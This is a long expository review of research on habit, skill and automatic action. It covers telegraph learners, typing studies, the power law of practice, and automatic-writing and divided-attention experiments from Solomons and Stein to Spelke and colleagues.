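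It makes sense that gym habits took months to form and handwashing habits took weeks, since a hospital worker may wash her hands many times in a shift and a gymgoer goes at most once or twice a day. But some of the workers may already have had the habit, as Buyalskaya acknowledges in Caltech's *no magic number for time it takes to form habits*. Predictability is also a doubtful sign of habit, because someone who looks at her diary every Monday, sees "gym" and decides to go is predictable but is acting on purpose.

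### Learning after thirty

People still form new habits after thirty. Singh and colleagues reviewed studies with average ages from 21.5 to 73.5, and programmes to reduce frailty produced a large rise in habit scores, though the estimate was imprecise. Participants in the lockdown study were aged 24 to 72, and McAlpine and colleagues found no relation between age and how fast automaticity grew. With 41 people and a poorly fitting model, they could have missed a moderate relation.

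These results count against the general idea, suggested by James's comparison of character to plaster, that an adult's nervous system has lost its capacity to acquire habits. But James could accept them and still hold that character sets, since a man of seventy who learns to stretch every morning may be as stubborn as ever. A twelve-week study of flossing can't settle his claims about character and accents. Testing the claim about character would require measuring the same people's traits repeatedly from their twenties into old age. For accents, researchers would need to compare people who began a language at different ages and then used it equally.

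The evidence on James's other maxims is thin. In the Swiss study, an app asked people on randomly chosen mornings to write a sentence committing themselves to the walk, and it sent reminders on randomly chosen days. Baretta and colleagues report tentatively that the two together helped. This supports a version of James's advice to make promises, but he recommended a single decisive start rather than a commitment repeated on many mornings. He quotes the German writer Julius Bahnsen, who compared a man who makes a fresh resolution every day to one who runs up to a ditch, stops at the edge and goes back for another run.

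The lockdown study found that people who rated their own self-control higher at the start gained automaticity faster. This is consistent with James's views, but it doesn't show that small unpleasant tasks increase self-control, which his last maxim depends on.

### Ease and persistence

Most of these studies measure habit as action that takes little attention. Lally and colleagues say they measured automaticity and not specifically habit, so we can't tell from their scores whether anyone would have kept doing the action once it no longer served a purpose.

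Buyalskaya and colleagues come closer to this question. They found that more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme designed to increase gym visits, and they compare this to experiments in which a habit continues after its reward has lost its value. The comparison is loose, because the programme gave people a reason to go more often, whereas the experiments remove the reason for acting. A woman who goes three times a week because she wants to may ignore an offer meant to add a fourth visit, and she may still stop going if the gym no longer does her any good.

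In two laboratory studies, a practised action became the wrong one. Carden and Wood (2018) describe experiments in which people practised making sushi in a computer game. Those with the strongest associations between one step and the next tended to keep to the old recipe even when they wanted to add a new ingredient. In the study of twelve-movement sequences, the longer people had trained, the more slips they made when the experimenters left out an item. Both results resemble James's example of the man who undresses to change for dinner and gets into bed, but here the experimenters controlled the practice and counted the errors.

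They still don't show that people had stopped caring about the result. A person may notice and correct a slip within a fraction of a second, whereas an action that no longer depends on its outcome should continue even when there is plenty of time to stop. Experimenters have tested for this in rats and found that such a habit can sometimes come to depend on its outcome again.

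## Telegraph operators: how a skill is built from smaller habits

James took most of his examples of skill from other writers, people he knew and his own life. In the 1890s two researchers in Indiana measured the skill of people learning telegraphy week by week. One telegraph operator taps out a message in Morse code, in which each letter is a pattern of short and long signals (dots and dashes). Another operator, many miles away, listens to the clicks and writes the message down.

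### Thirty-seven operators

Noble Harter, who knew telegraphy from experience, began studying telegraph operators at Indiana University in March 1893 with William Lowe Bryan, a professor there. In *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (1897), they describe eleven months of preliminary study, in which Harter cross-examined 37 operators employed by the Wabash Railway and Western Union. Seven were experts, 22 were average, and eight had barely enough skill to keep their jobs. Bryan and Harter also recorded working operators' signals to measure the dots, dashes and gaps, and tested learners weekly on how fast they could send and receive.

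Mullins (1992) summarises the results for the US Army in *Motor Control in Keyboard Tasks and Research on Morse Code Copy*. Beginners could send faster than they could receive, while the reverse was true of experts. Learners seemed to enjoy sending but treated practice in receiving as "painful and fatiguing drudgery". Operators were slower and less accurate with messages in cipher than with ordinary words, which suggests that they relied on knowing the words as well as the letters.

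Many operators worked for years without getting any faster at receiving. Yet when one of them had to reach a higher speed to qualify for a different post, he could easily do it. This is hard to reconcile with James's idea that every repetition clears a nerve path a little further, because years of daily work should then have made these men fast whether or not their jobs required it.

### The flat stretch

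In the weekly tests, sending improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Receiving improved for a time, stopped just below the slowest speed in use on the main lines, and stayed there for weeks before improving again. Psychologists call a flat stretch between two periods of improvement a plateau.

Operators told Bryan and Harter that near the end of the flat stretch in their learning, messages on the main line still sounded like meaningless clatter, much as they had months before. Then, within a few days, they could understand them. This testimony is less independent of the curves than it looks, because all 37 operators had jobs. People who gave up during the flat stretch, or who never had one and thought nothing of it, were less likely to be represented in these accounts.

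James's idea of habit as a path worn by repetition doesn't easily explain why a learner would go weeks without getting faster and then speed up a lot. Bryan and Harter therefore looked for something that could improve during those weeks without increasing the learner's speed.

### Letters, words and sentences

Their second paper, *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899), begins with the idea that nearly everyone is mainly occupied with acquiring or using an "association of habits", whether in a trade, a game or a language. To find out which habits made up telegraphy, they sent a learner unconnected letters, unconnected words, and ordinary connected text.

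As the months went by, the operator became faster at taking down unconnected words than loose letters, and faster still with connected text. If he had taken down everything letter by letter, he should have managed the same number of letters a minute with all three. Bryan and Harter concluded that he had acquired habits for whole words, and others for phrases, on top of his habits for letters.

They called this arrangement a hierarchy of habits. The smallest habits are parts of larger ones, which are parts of still larger ones. Once a person has thoroughly learned a habit at any level, it works as one unit, and he no longer notices its parts. They used this hierarchy to explain the plateau. During it, the learner's letter habits were nearly as fast as they would get, but they still took all his attention. He had none to spare for words and phrases until the letter habits became automatic,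 and then his speed rose again.

In the hierarchy, practice changes the units the learner works with, whereas in James's chain the movements stay the same and practice only makes it easier to get from one to the next. A beginner hears a dash, four dots and a single dot, and works out T, H and E, while an expert hears the word "the".

Bryan and Harter thought automatic habits gave the operator more freedom. A beginner struggles for each letter, but an expert can think about what the message means and let several words go by before writing them down. If a signal is unclear, he can use the rest of the sentence to work it out. They wrote that automatism is the hands and feet of genius, though not genius itself. But they also estimated that it took ten years to produce a thoroughly seasoned operator for press dispatches.

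The test with three kinds of material doesn't rule out guessing. Someone who has taken down "the train will arr" can guess the next letters from his knowledge of English, so the learner's advantage with connected text might come from guessing rather than from a habit of telegraphy. Bryan and Harter could reply that guessing takes spare attention, which a beginner lacks even though he knows English just as well. That would defend their claim about attention, but it would still be unclear whether operators form habits for whole phrases.

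Sending had no plateau, which is another problem for them. A sender also has to learn letters and words, so if a learner must make one level automatic before starting on the next, his sending should have had a plateau too. Perhaps it didn't because a sender sets his own pace. He can slow down for a difficult word, whereas a receiver who is still working out one letter misses the next.

### Later learners without a plateau

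Fred Keller, an American behaviourist, devised better methods of teaching Morse code during the Second World War, as *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner* recounts. In 1958 he reviewed the evidence about learners in a paper called "The Phantom Plateau". Later learners had improved without any such flat stretch, and he concluded that it wasn't a normal stage in learning the code. Mullins agrees that other researchers couldn't reproduce Bryan and Harter's result. Even the original curves may not show much. Watson (2002), of Indiana University, wrote to a mailing list on hearing that, statistically, the plateaus seemed to be "more in the eye of the beholder", though his message also called the data remarkable. (This was a passing comment and not an analysis.)

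Group averages can't settle the matter, since they can hide plateaus as easily as sudden jumps. Bryan and Harter avoided this problem by plotting each learner separately, as Lally and colleagues did later. But a few learners aren't enough to establish a stage that everyone goes through, and separate curves also make it easier to mistake a few bad weeks for a plateau.

A learner may also stop improving because of the training method rather than anything to do with letters and words. In Keller's method, the learner heard a signal, had a few seconds to write the letter, and then heard the instructor name it. Learners had difficulty only when they moved up to five words a minute, because the signals came closer together and the instructor didn't name them until the end of the series. Keller got learners past this by changing the training, for example by shortening the pause for writing from three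 seconds to two before they moved up. A teacher who didn't make such changes might have seen a plateau and wrongly attributed it to how the mind learns.

*Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) describes a simulated learner whose task gets harder by a fixed step whenever his skill catches up with it. His performance levels off, dips when the harder task begins, and then rises above its earlier level. The model has no equivalent of letters or words. Its pattern of progress fits the experienced operators, who got faster when a new post demanded it, but it fits the learners less well, because they got stuck while main-line messages were still too hard for them.

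*Plateaus and Asymptotes* distinguishes a plateau from an asymptote, the limit that performance approaches. The experienced operators had stopped improving well short of any limit. There is good evidence for their plateau, but the hierarchy of habits has little to do with it.

Bryan and Harter claimed that skill has levels and that a lower level must become automatic before the next can form. The plateau supported only the second claim, so skill could still have levels even if learners don't usually have a plateau. If people start learning common words while they are still slow at rare letters, the levels can develop together and the learner's speed can rise smoothly. Bryan and Harter allowed for some overlap between learning letters and learning words.

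An investigator named Tulloss found little difference between how well people received sentences, unrelated words, nonsense and random letters. Mullins takes this as evidence against plateaus, but it is stronger evidence against the levels, because it suggests that Tulloss's learners gained little from word or phrase habits. The result conflicts with the 1899 test and with the finding that operators were worse at cipher. We would need to know how experienced the learners were, because beginners who take down one letter at a time should do equally well with all four kinds of material. Better evidence for levels comes from another skill.

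### Two levels in typing

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump proposed that a skilled typist works at two levels, an upper one they call the outer loop and a lower one called the inner loop. In the outer loop, she reads or thinks of a sentence and passes it on one word at a time. The inner loop turns each word into a series of keystrokes without her knowing the details.

Logan and Crump tested this by asking skilled typists to pay attention to the details of their typing. Depending on a cue given before each word, the typists typed either the whole word or only the letters that belonged to one hand. They were much slower and made more mistakes when they had to type only one hand's letters. A summary of Logan's research, posted on the grants website Grantome, reports five to six times the usual number of errors.

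The trouble must come from attending to the hands, not from the extra work of leaving letters out. When the experimenters marked the same letters by colour, typing didn't suffer, and when they cued a hand, it suffered even if there were no keystrokes to leave out. A typist can see a letter's colour, but to find out which hand types it she has to watch her fingers, which she can do only if they slow down.

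In another experiment, the computer secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes they hadn't made. The typists mostly believed the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors. But their fingers slowed down after real mistakes, including those the computer had corrected, and didn't slow down after the false ones. This is much better evidence than slow typing alone that typists use different information to judge the word and to control their fingers.

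Mullins describes a study in which touch typists copied sentences as fast with broken grammar and meaning as with both intact, while other typists slowed down as the sentences got worse. But even highly skilled typists are slower with random letters. So touch typists seem to gain a good deal from familiar words or groups of letters, and little or nothing from phrases. This supports two levels of Bryan and Harter's hierarchy, but not the whole of it.

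Typists can also stop in the middle of a word. When they hear a signal to stop, they type only one or two more letters on average, however long the word is. They also notice many of their mistakes immediately, before they reach the end of a group of letters. Salthouse, whom Mullins also cites, took this as evidence against large units. He found that typists became much slower when they could see only one letter at a time. This happened with random letters as well as normal text, so seeing ahead must do more than help typists recognize familiar words. He suggested that skilled typists begin processing later letters while they are still typing earlier ones.

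Overlap of this kind is compatible with two levels, since the outer loop can pass on a word whose keystrokes then overlap. But some of the speed Bryan and Harter attributed to larger habits may come from doing several small things at once.

Logan has since suggested how the inner loop might choose the next key. The typist has a goal, such as typing "dog", and a record of the keys she has struck so far. Together these retrieve from memory the key that followed in the same circumstances before. This restores part of James's chain, since each keystroke helps determine the next. But the goal also helps prompt each keystroke, so the same letter can be followed by different letters in different words.

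None of these experiments followed novices until they became experts. In another summary on Grantome, the researchers acknowledge that they still have to find out how the lower level develops. Novices attend to one keystroke at a time and experts only to what they want to type, but comparing the two groups doesn't show how a novice becomes an expert.

### Why practice makes people faster

Psychologists often describe the effect of practice on speed with a formula called the power law of practice:

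time = a + b·N^(−c)

Here N is the number of the trial, a is the time that no amount of practice removes, b is the extra time on the first trial, and c sets how fast the extra time shrinks. Suppose that for one typist a is 300 milliseconds, b is 900 milliseconds and c is 0.5. On trial 1 she takes 300 + 900 = 1,200 milliseconds. On trial 9 the extra time is 900 divided by 3, so she takes 600. On trial 100 it is 900 divided by 10, so she takes 390. Her time falls by 600 milliseconds between trials 1 and 9, but by only 210 over the next 91 trials.

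The power law differs from the curve that Lally and colleagues fitted to their volunteers' habits. In their curve, the gap left before the habit levels off shrinks by the same fraction every day, whereas under the power law each halving takes longer than the last. The typist's extra time is down to 450 milliseconds at trial 4, 225 at trial 16 and about 112 at trial 64, so the trial number quadruples with each halving.

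*The adaptability of physiological systems optimizes performance* (2008) warns that the power law may hold only while the task stays constant, and a telegraph learner's task changes as he moves on to faster messages. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found in 2000 that curves like Lally's usually fitted individual people better than a power curve did. Averaging the results of many people who learn at different rates can produce a power curve.

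The formula also doesn't explain why people get faster. James would say that the path gets easier to travel. In 1988 Logan proposed instead that people start remembering the answer rather than working it out. Mullins quotes his phrase for this, "single-step, direct-access retrieval of past solutions from memory".

One of his tasks was alphabet arithmetic, in which people judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. At first they counted forward from A, so A + 5 took longer than A + 2. After enough practice on the same problems, the size of the number hardly affected how long they took, which is hard to explain if they were still counting, even very quickly.

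In Logan's theory, each time someone solves a problem, she stores a separate memory of the solution. When the problem comes up again, she starts retrieving all these memories at once while also starting a step-by-step method, such as counting, and uses whichever gives an answer first. Early on, counting is usually faster, but later she has so many memories that one of them nearly always comes back before she finishes counting. Each answer comes from either memory or counting, but the share that comes from memory grows gradually.

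Dice can illustrate why more memories give a faster answer. The average roll of one die is 3.5. If you roll two and keep the lower, the average is about 2.5. With three it is about 2, and with ten about 1.2. Adding dice makes at least one low roll more likely, even though the individual dice don't change, and each extra die lowers the average by less than the one before.

The same reasoning can produce the power law. Suppose the chance that one memory takes longer than a time t is

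e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s is a typical retrieval time and k describes how the times spread around it. The chance that all n memories take longer than t is this number multiplied by itself n times:

e^(−n(t/s)^k)

That is the original formula with s replaced by s·n^(−1/k), so the average time of the winning memory shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k). If k is 2, it shrinks as n^(−0.5), like the extra time in the typing example.

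This does more than fit a curve, because it also predicts that the variation in a person's times will shrink at the same rate as the average, and Logan reported that it did. But the prediction depends on the assumption about retrieval times and on treating the memories as independent.

Logan's theory also implies that what people learn is specific to the items they practise. Someone who has practised A + 2 a hundred times should be no faster with K + 4. Yet a telegraph operator or a typist can handle a name she has never seen or heard before. The theory can account for this if she stores memories of letters and parts of words as well as whole words, but it then needs levels, as Bryan and Harter's theory does.

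### Constant pairings

Practice doesn't always make an action automatic. Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider showed this in 1977 in experiments where people searched for letters or digits in rapidly changing displays. In one condition, the characters people searched for were never among those they had to ignore. After practice, the number of characters they had to check made little difference. In the other condition, a letter that was a target on one trial might be one to ignore on the next. Even after thousands of trials, people in this condition still took longer when they had more characters to check.

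Repetition makes a response automatic only if the same cue calls for the same response each time. Mullins cites later work by Pellegrino, who found that some parts of a task could become automatic while others didn't, apparently depending on whether the pairing of cue and response was constant. Logan's theory explains this easily, since a store of past solutions is useful only if those solutions are consistent.

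In another of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, people practised for 2,100 trials searching for letters from the first half of the alphabet while ignoring letters from the second half. Then the experimenters swapped the two sets. People did worse than they had at the beginning of the experiment, and took nearly a thousand trials to get back to their starting level. They knew about the swap and were trying to follow it, so knowing that a practised response was wrong didn't remove it. With enough practice, though, they learned the new response.

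Constant pairing may also explain which habits a telegraph operator acquires. In Morse code, a dot followed by a dash always means A, so the habit for A can become automatic. The letter after A varies, so a fixed link from A to the next letter would be of little use. Within a common word, the order of the letters is fixed. The order of words mostly varies, which fits the touch typists who gained nothing when the words formed a meaningful sentence. Stock phrases are an exception, and railway messages are full of them. An operator who took down the same few phrases all day could have acquired habits for them that a typist copying all sorts of text would not.

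## Writing to dictation while reading a novel: an experiment on automatic action

In the 1890s, Leon Solomons and Gertrude Stein, two students at Harvard, tried to write down words without noticing them. One read a novel while the other dictated, and the reader's hand was supposed to take the dictation by itself. They reported the results in *Normal Motor Automatism* (1896). Stein, then an undergraduate, later became famous as a writer.

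### Second personalities

Doctors at the time diagnosed hysteria in patients who had, for example, a numb or paralysed arm and no injury to explain it. Some of these patients also did complicated things they knew nothing about afterwards, as if a second person were acting through them. Some writers took this "second personality" literally. Others replied that healthy people do a great deal without noticing, and told stories like James's about men who undress absent-mindedly.

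Solomons and Stein wanted better evidence than stories. They set out to find how much an ordinary person can do automatically, and whether that is enough to explain what the second personality does. They left open whether a hidden consciousness accompanies automatic acts, because they thought no experiment could settle that.

They divided the second personality's abilities into four: moving without meaning to, acting on an idea, responding to a sensation, and using memory and invention. They tried to produce each one separately in themselves. They were the only two subjects and considered themselves perfectly ordinary.

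The first trials used a planchette, here a glass plate that rolled on metal balls and held a pencil. The subject rested a hand on it and became as absorbed as possible in a novel. The arm rarely started by itself, but it tended to keep moving once the experimenter had started it. If the experimenter guided it through a row of m's and let go, it continued to make m's, which slowly degenerated into wide ovals. Once the ovals had become a habit, the arm went back to them whenever the experimenter released it. The subject often noticed none of this. When he noticed, he felt that his arm was moving and that he had nothing to do with it.

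In the second set of trials, the reader kept scribbling with a pencil on paper. Now and then the hand wrote a short word from the novel, such as "the" or "in". It seldom got past the beginning of a long word, perhaps because the eyes had moved on to other words.

### What dropped out first

Taking dictation was much harder. At first the reader saw the words of the story without grasping their meaning, and stopped reading whenever a dictated word came. After a few hours' practice he could read comfortably with an interruption every 15 or 20 seconds, but he did this by switching his attention quickly between reading and writing. His hand began to write by itself only when the story became too interesting to leave.

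Solomons and Stein distinguished four things that a person may notice when writing a dictated word. He hears the word, and he has what they called a motor impulse, a sense of being about to write that includes some idea of how the word looks or how writing it feels. He may also make an effort, and he knows from sensations in his arm what he has written.

The feeling of effort disappeared first. The writing still seemed entirely voluntary, but it no longer felt like an achievement. The effort returned when the arm was tired or the dictating voice dropped too low. The motor impulse disappeared next, along with the sense that the writing was one's own. The reader heard the word and knew his hand had written it, but didn't feel that he had done it. After the early training, most of the experiment went on in this state.

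This result is puzzling for anyone who defines a voluntary action as one that the agent has an idea of beforehand. The reader knew what his hand would write, because he had just heard the word. Solomons and Stein concluded that foreknowledge isn't enough to make an act feel like one's own. They suggested that the motor impulse also contains a direct awareness of the nerve current on its way to the muscles, though they admitted they could put hardly any evidence for this into words.

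In the last stage the reader lost awareness of the sound and of his arm as well, but only at intervals. These lapses often lasted for five or six words, and several might follow one another with only a flash of awareness between them. Solomons and Stein don't give the speed of dictation at this stage, so we can't convert the words into seconds. Awareness always returned through the hand, never through the sound of the dictation, and the reader would suddenly find that he was writing.

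The writer was still doing a task they had agreed to do. The writing was automatic in that it took little attention, but it still served a purpose, and nobody tested whether it would have continued without one.

### Reading aloud, verse and nonsense

Automatic reading was much easier. The subject read something dull aloud in a low voice while the other person read him an exciting story. After the first few trials, he could read as much as a page without knowing it. He read in a monotone but paused in the right places, and he sometimes replaced a word with a similar-sounding one that made no sense. Words from the exciting story also slipped in. When he became aware of his own voice, it sounded to him like someone else's.

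They then combined the two tasks. The person taking dictation read a novel aloud, and the person dictating listened to it. At interesting moments, both were absorbed in the story and did their part of the dictation without knowing it.

To test memory, the subject wrote out poems that he knew by heart but had never written down, and he did this while listening to someone read. Solomons and Stein concluded that a person can do something automatically the first time, provided he has done all the parts before. This goes further than James's chain, in which practice links one particular movement to the next.

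Automatic writing was less impressive when the words were not dictated. Stein learned to let her hand write without directing it, while she read the words three or four behind the pencil. The results were mostly grammatical, often repetitive and rarely about anything. One specimen reads "When he could not be the longest and thus to be", and continues in the same way. Flashes of awareness came every six or seven words, and even the little sense the writing made might have come from these flashes.

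Solomons and Stein thought this was enough. They believed that the second personality shows few abilities beyond these and that hysteria is a disease of attention. The patient can't attend to his arm, whereas they had learned, with difficulty, not to attend to theirs.

The argument is weakest for the patients who interested people most, those whose second personality seemed to reason or pursue a purpose. Solomons and Stein said such a patient might have unusual habits nobody knew about, or might be influenced by a fixed idea. But an observer can always suppose an unknown habit, and the two researchers didn't try to produce a fixed idea in themselves. P. Mentz, who reviewed the paper for a German journal, accepted that some details matched hysterical double consciousness but complained that Solomons and Stein had passed over many differences.

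### Forgotten or never noticed

A person can't observe his own unconsciousness while it lasts, so Solomons and Stein could only notice afterwards that they remembered nothing. They recognized the objection that they might have been conscious of each word and forgotten it at once. Dugald Stewart had explained the harpsichord player's unnoticed decisions in the same way a century earlier.

Their first answer was that the objection applies equally to hysterical patients, since the only evidence that they were unconscious is also that they don't remember. If the question is whether the two cases are alike, it doesn't matter how both are finally explained. This is fair, but it gives no reason to think either the patients or the students were unconscious.

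Their second answer was that they had often experienced what Stewart described, and it seemed different. For much of the experiment they couldn't recall a single word they had written, yet felt sure they had been writing and had been conscious of every word. The experimenter could dictate the same sentence over and over, and at the end the writer wouldn't know what it was. Slow dictation made this more likely, and they supposed that the writer forgot each word before the next one came and so couldn't connect the two.

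Solomons and Stein reported that the blank stretches came suddenly, sometimes in the middle of a period that the writer remembered perfectly well. If these stretches were just a more extreme kind of forgetting, they should have come on gradually as memory got worse. The speed of dictation did not affect them, as long as the hand could keep up.

This counts against the idea that a single process of forgetting deepened until nothing was left. But there may be two kinds of forgetting. A man may remember that he had lunch but not what he ate, or he may forget the whole hour. Forgetting the words and forgetting that one was writing could have different causes and come on differently, even if the writer was conscious both times. Solomons and Stein also relied on memory to tell the two states apart. They were judging their own experience, knew which result they hoped for, and didn't count how often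 each state occurred.

When June Downey and John Anderson repeated the experiment at the University of Wyoming in 1915, they remained aware of what they were writing throughout. Hirst, Neisser and Spelke, who describe this in a 1978 magazine article, think such reports depend at least as much on people's beliefs about consciousness as on their experience. The two pairs may also have differed in how absorbed they were in their books, but neither pair measured how well they followed the story.

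### Ninety-one students

Stein continued alone with a larger group, testing 41 men and 50 women from Harvard and Radcliffe for *Cultivated Motor Automatism* (1898). Each sat with closed eyes and one forearm on a board that hung from the ceiling, while Stein chatted with them or told them to daydream. She guided the board into circles or figures of eight and then let go. Only five of the men and four of the women gave no automatic response.

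So the tendency wasn't limited to two Harvard students who had a theory about it. But Stein had shown only that it was common for the simplest of the four abilities, continuing a circular movement, which is much simpler than writing dictated words. She also sometimes left her hand on the board so that people couldn't tell who was moving it.

She also found that distraction wasn't always necessary. One type of person, excitable and easily interested, wrote best in lively conversation and stopped when it flagged. Another type, placid and poor at concentrating, wrote best when quiet and a little sleepy, and usually stopped when trying to explain something. Stein thought both results confirmed that automatic movement depends on taking attention off the arm, since the second type had little attention to take away. She admitted that these were composite portraits and that few people fitted either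 well. She also judged her subjects' characters and movements herself, so her expectations about one could have affected her view of the other.

In her most useful cases, she could compare what people thought they had written with what was on the paper. One man thought first of "cat" and then of "rat". Afterwards he said that he might have written "cat" but certainly not "rat", but he had clearly written "rat". Another subject kept drawing the same meaningless curves, convinced that they were a word. People could thus be unaware of a word they had written or believe they had written one when they had not, which is a good reason not to base an account of automatic action on their reports alone.

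### Diane and John

Eighty years after the original experiment, Spelke, Hirst and Neisser repeated it with measurements in *Skills of divided attention* (1976). They hired two Cornell students, Diane and John, for an hour a day, five days a week, over about seventeen weeks. The students read short stories silently while an experimenter dictated unrelated words at about ten a minute. After most stories they answered questions on the plot and characters.

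Diane and John both read much more slowly at first, and their handwriting deteriorated. By about the fourth week their handwriting looked normal and their reading was approaching its usual speed. In the seventh week, Diane averaged 331 words a minute with dictation and 329 without it, while John averaged 477 with it and 491 without. John's comprehension score was also lower with dictation, at 86 per cent against 96. But on a stricter test some weeks later, he recalled 90 per cent of the ideas in a passage with dictation and 88 per cent without.

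The researchers then tested whether the students knew what they were writing. Without warning, they put twenty related words in a row in the middle of a list. Diane and John wrote down the names of twenty vehicles, or several complete sentences, without noticing. When they saw the lists later, they found it hard to believe they had written them. Other people who took similar dictation without reading noticed the categories and sentences immediately. Diane and John did notice rhymes at once, so they were hearing the words but missing their meaning.

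The researchers next told the students that some lists would contain related words and asked them to say so when they noticed any. The students then caught every set of rhymes and nearly every category. Diane noticed 42 of 69 sentences and John 41 of 55. Their reading suffered at first and then recovered. Without these later results, the experiment would have supported Solomons and Stein.

Finally, the students had to write the category instead of the word, such as "furniture" for "chair", which requires knowing what the word means. Their reading slowed again but returned to normal speed with further practice. Diane answered all the comprehension questions correctly with or without the task. John got 81 per cent right with it and 88 per cent without, which was within his usual range.

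The students' writing first became mechanical, and with more practice and a new instruction they began to understand what they were writing. Practice therefore doesn't only move actions from attentive to mechanical, as people often assume. Spelke and colleagues argued that attention is a skill people learn for particular situations, and that studies of unpractised people therefore underestimate how much people can do at the same time.

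### Were they switching?

Perhaps Diane and John had just become very quick at switching between reading and dictation. Stories are partly predictable, so a reader could deal with the dictation during the easy words. To test this, Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980), in *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity*, trained four students on stories and three on encyclopedia articles, which are harder to predict. Each student trained until their average reading speeds with and without dictation were within 15 words a minute of each other and their comprehension scores were nearly equal, which took between 35 and 50 days. Then each student changed to the other kind of text.

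If the story readers had been relying on predictable words, the encyclopedia should have slowed them down. It slowed only one of the four, a fast reader called Mary, who needed eight more days of practice.

This isn't a very severe test, because the two kinds of text didn't differ much. When the researchers deleted fifty words from each passage, people correctly restored about 25 in the stories and 21 in the articles. Switching attention between reading and writing might also slow reading too little to measure. At ten dictated words a minute, a reader hears one every six seconds. If she needs to attend to each word for only a fifth of a second and can then finish writing it automatically, she loses a thirtieth of her reading time. If she normally reads 300 words a minute, she would read ten fewer and still meet the researchers' standard.

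Hirst and colleagues replied that no experiment could refute the switching explanation if switching can be arbitrarily fast. That is a good objection to unlimited speed, but a specific figure such as a fifth of a second can be tested. Faster dictation would make the time lost to switching easier to detect, and their second experiment used faster dictation.

### Mary and Arlene

In that experiment people copied whole sentences while reading, which was so difficult that most of them failed. Two students in an earlier attempt made little progress in 21 weeks, and a third, Tom, gave up after 77 sessions. Mary succeeded with five-word sentences after 114 sessions. Arlene, a former secretary who said she used to type while talking on the telephone, learned three-word sentences quickly but never mastered five-word ones. The results therefore show what two people could do, one of whom had unusual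 experience.

The researchers tested in three ways whether Mary and Arlene understood the dictated sentences. The first test compared their copying errors in sentences with their errors in the same words in random order. Mary made 8 errors in sentences and 55 in random strings, and Arlene made 27 and 58. Meaning or grammar must have helped them decide between words that sound alike.

Mary and Arlene then took a memory test, with the first noun of each item as a reminder. Mary recalled 30 words from the sentences and 3 from the random strings. Arlene recalled 49 from the sentences and 7 from the strings.

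In the third test, the dictation contained groups of three related sentences, such as "Their house burned. Everything was destroyed. Firemen arrived late." Afterwards the women had to say which sentences in a new list they had already heard. "Everything was burned" seemed more familiar to them than "Firemen were burned". They had heard neither sentence, and both consist of words from the dictation, so the first could only have seemed more familiar because they had combined the meanings of different sentences. Yet neither woman had noticed that the sentences came in related groups.

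Constant pairing of a cue with a response might explain how a practised writer spells "chair" on hearing it, but it can't explain how Mary combined three sentences she had never heard before. This is the best reason for thinking that she and Arlene had learned to do two meaningful tasks together. If they hadn't, they should have failed to understand either the reading or the dictation, but they understood both.

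The claim that taking dictation did not impair their reading is less secure. The researchers compared reading with and without sentence dictation in three rounds of tests and found no statistically significant loss. But Mary's comprehension was lower with dictation in all three rounds, by 12 percentage points in the first and 2 in the last. Arlene read more slowly with dictation in all three. In the last round, when the researchers measured copying and memory, she averaged 444 words a minute with dictation and 551 without, though she understood slightly more with it. Each round had only five to eleven stories per condition. Mary and Arlene could have switched between the tasks a little without the tests clearly showing it, but that wouldn't explain how people who at first could barely combine the tasks came to do both so well.

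### What would count as automatic

Lucas and Bub (1981), in *Can practice result in the ability to divide attention*, accepted that Mary and Arlene had processed the meaning of the sentences but denied that this proved they had paid attention to them. They thought people can also process meaning automatically, including relations between sentences. They objected that the experimenters had tested only one of several signs of automatic action.

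Neisser, Hirst and Spelke (1981), in *Limited Capacity Theories and the Notion of Automaticity*, answered that "automatic" has two meanings. For Solomons and Stein, an automatic act was one outside awareness. In many later theories, the mind has a central mechanism that can do only a limited amount at once, and an automatic act is one that doesn't need it. In these theories, the central mechanism does the difficult work, such as understanding language. If people can understand new sentences and combine their meanings without it, it has little left to do.

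That is a strong reply to theories of limited capacity, but it doesn't affect Solomons and Stein's claim about awareness. Neisser and colleagues agreed that their students had probably been unaware of some of what they wrote, and said that no satisfactory method existed for answering questions about consciousness. Mary's failure to notice the groups of sentences is at least as good an example of unnoticed mental work as anything in the 1896 paper. Solomons and Stein attributed the acts they were unaware of to habit and simple memory, but Mary was equally unaware while drawing conclusions from what she heard, so a lack of awareness doesn't show that only habit or simple memory is involved.

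## Patients who cannot feel their limbs: James on voluntary action

Solomons and Stein suspected that when people do something on purpose, they faintly feel the nerve current going out to their muscles. James had already argued against this in his chapter on the will in the *Principles*. He thought that a simple voluntary action needs only a prior idea of how the movement will feel, look or sound. Part of his evidence came from patients who could not feel their limbs.

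### The first time is never voluntary

James was once standing at a railway station with a small child when an express train thundered past. The child jumped, turned pale, burst into tears and ran to hide his face against him. James had little doubt that the boy was almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train.

James concluded that nobody can will a movement before having made it involuntarily. To will it, a person needs an idea of it, and that idea has to come from memory. The memory may be of "resident" effects, which are feelings in the muscles, joints and skin of the part that moved, or of "remote" effects, such as the sight of the hand or the sound of a piano note.

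A movement therefore starts as a reflex or an accident. The person can then make it at will, and practice can turn it into a habit. Hartley had described the same order in babies learning to grasp.

Learning by watching others looks like an exception to James's claim, and he deliberately left it out. Greenwald (1970), in *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control*, cites reports of children under two who imitated an action some time after seeing it. James could reply that the children had already made each of the smaller movements involved and were only combining them in a new way. That would save his claim but limit it to very simple movements, which most people first made too early to remember.

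### Strümpell's boy and Landry's patient

The German physician Adolf Strümpell described a boy who could sense only through his right eye and left ear. Strümpell and his colleagues bandaged the boy's eyes, carried him about the room, laid him on a table and bent his arms and legs into bizarre positions. He suspected nothing and was astonished when they took the bandage off. He could easily raise his arm when told to with his eyes shut. After a minute or two the arm began to sink, but he insisted that he could still hold it up. When someone held his fingers still, he believed he was opening and closing his hand.

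With his eyes open, the boy could manage a movement by looking first at the object in front of him and then at his arm, which he watched until the movement was over. In 1855 the French physician Landry described a patient who could touch his thumb to each finger while he watched, but with his eyes closed he found the right finger only by chance. James also mentions a woman who could hold her baby safely only while she looked at it.

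James took these cases to show an "absolute need of guiding sensations" in any series of movements. He thought that in a habitual series each sensation sets off the next movement by itself, while in a voluntary series the person has to know how far she has got before she can will the next step. The guiding sensation can come from the eyes or from the limb.

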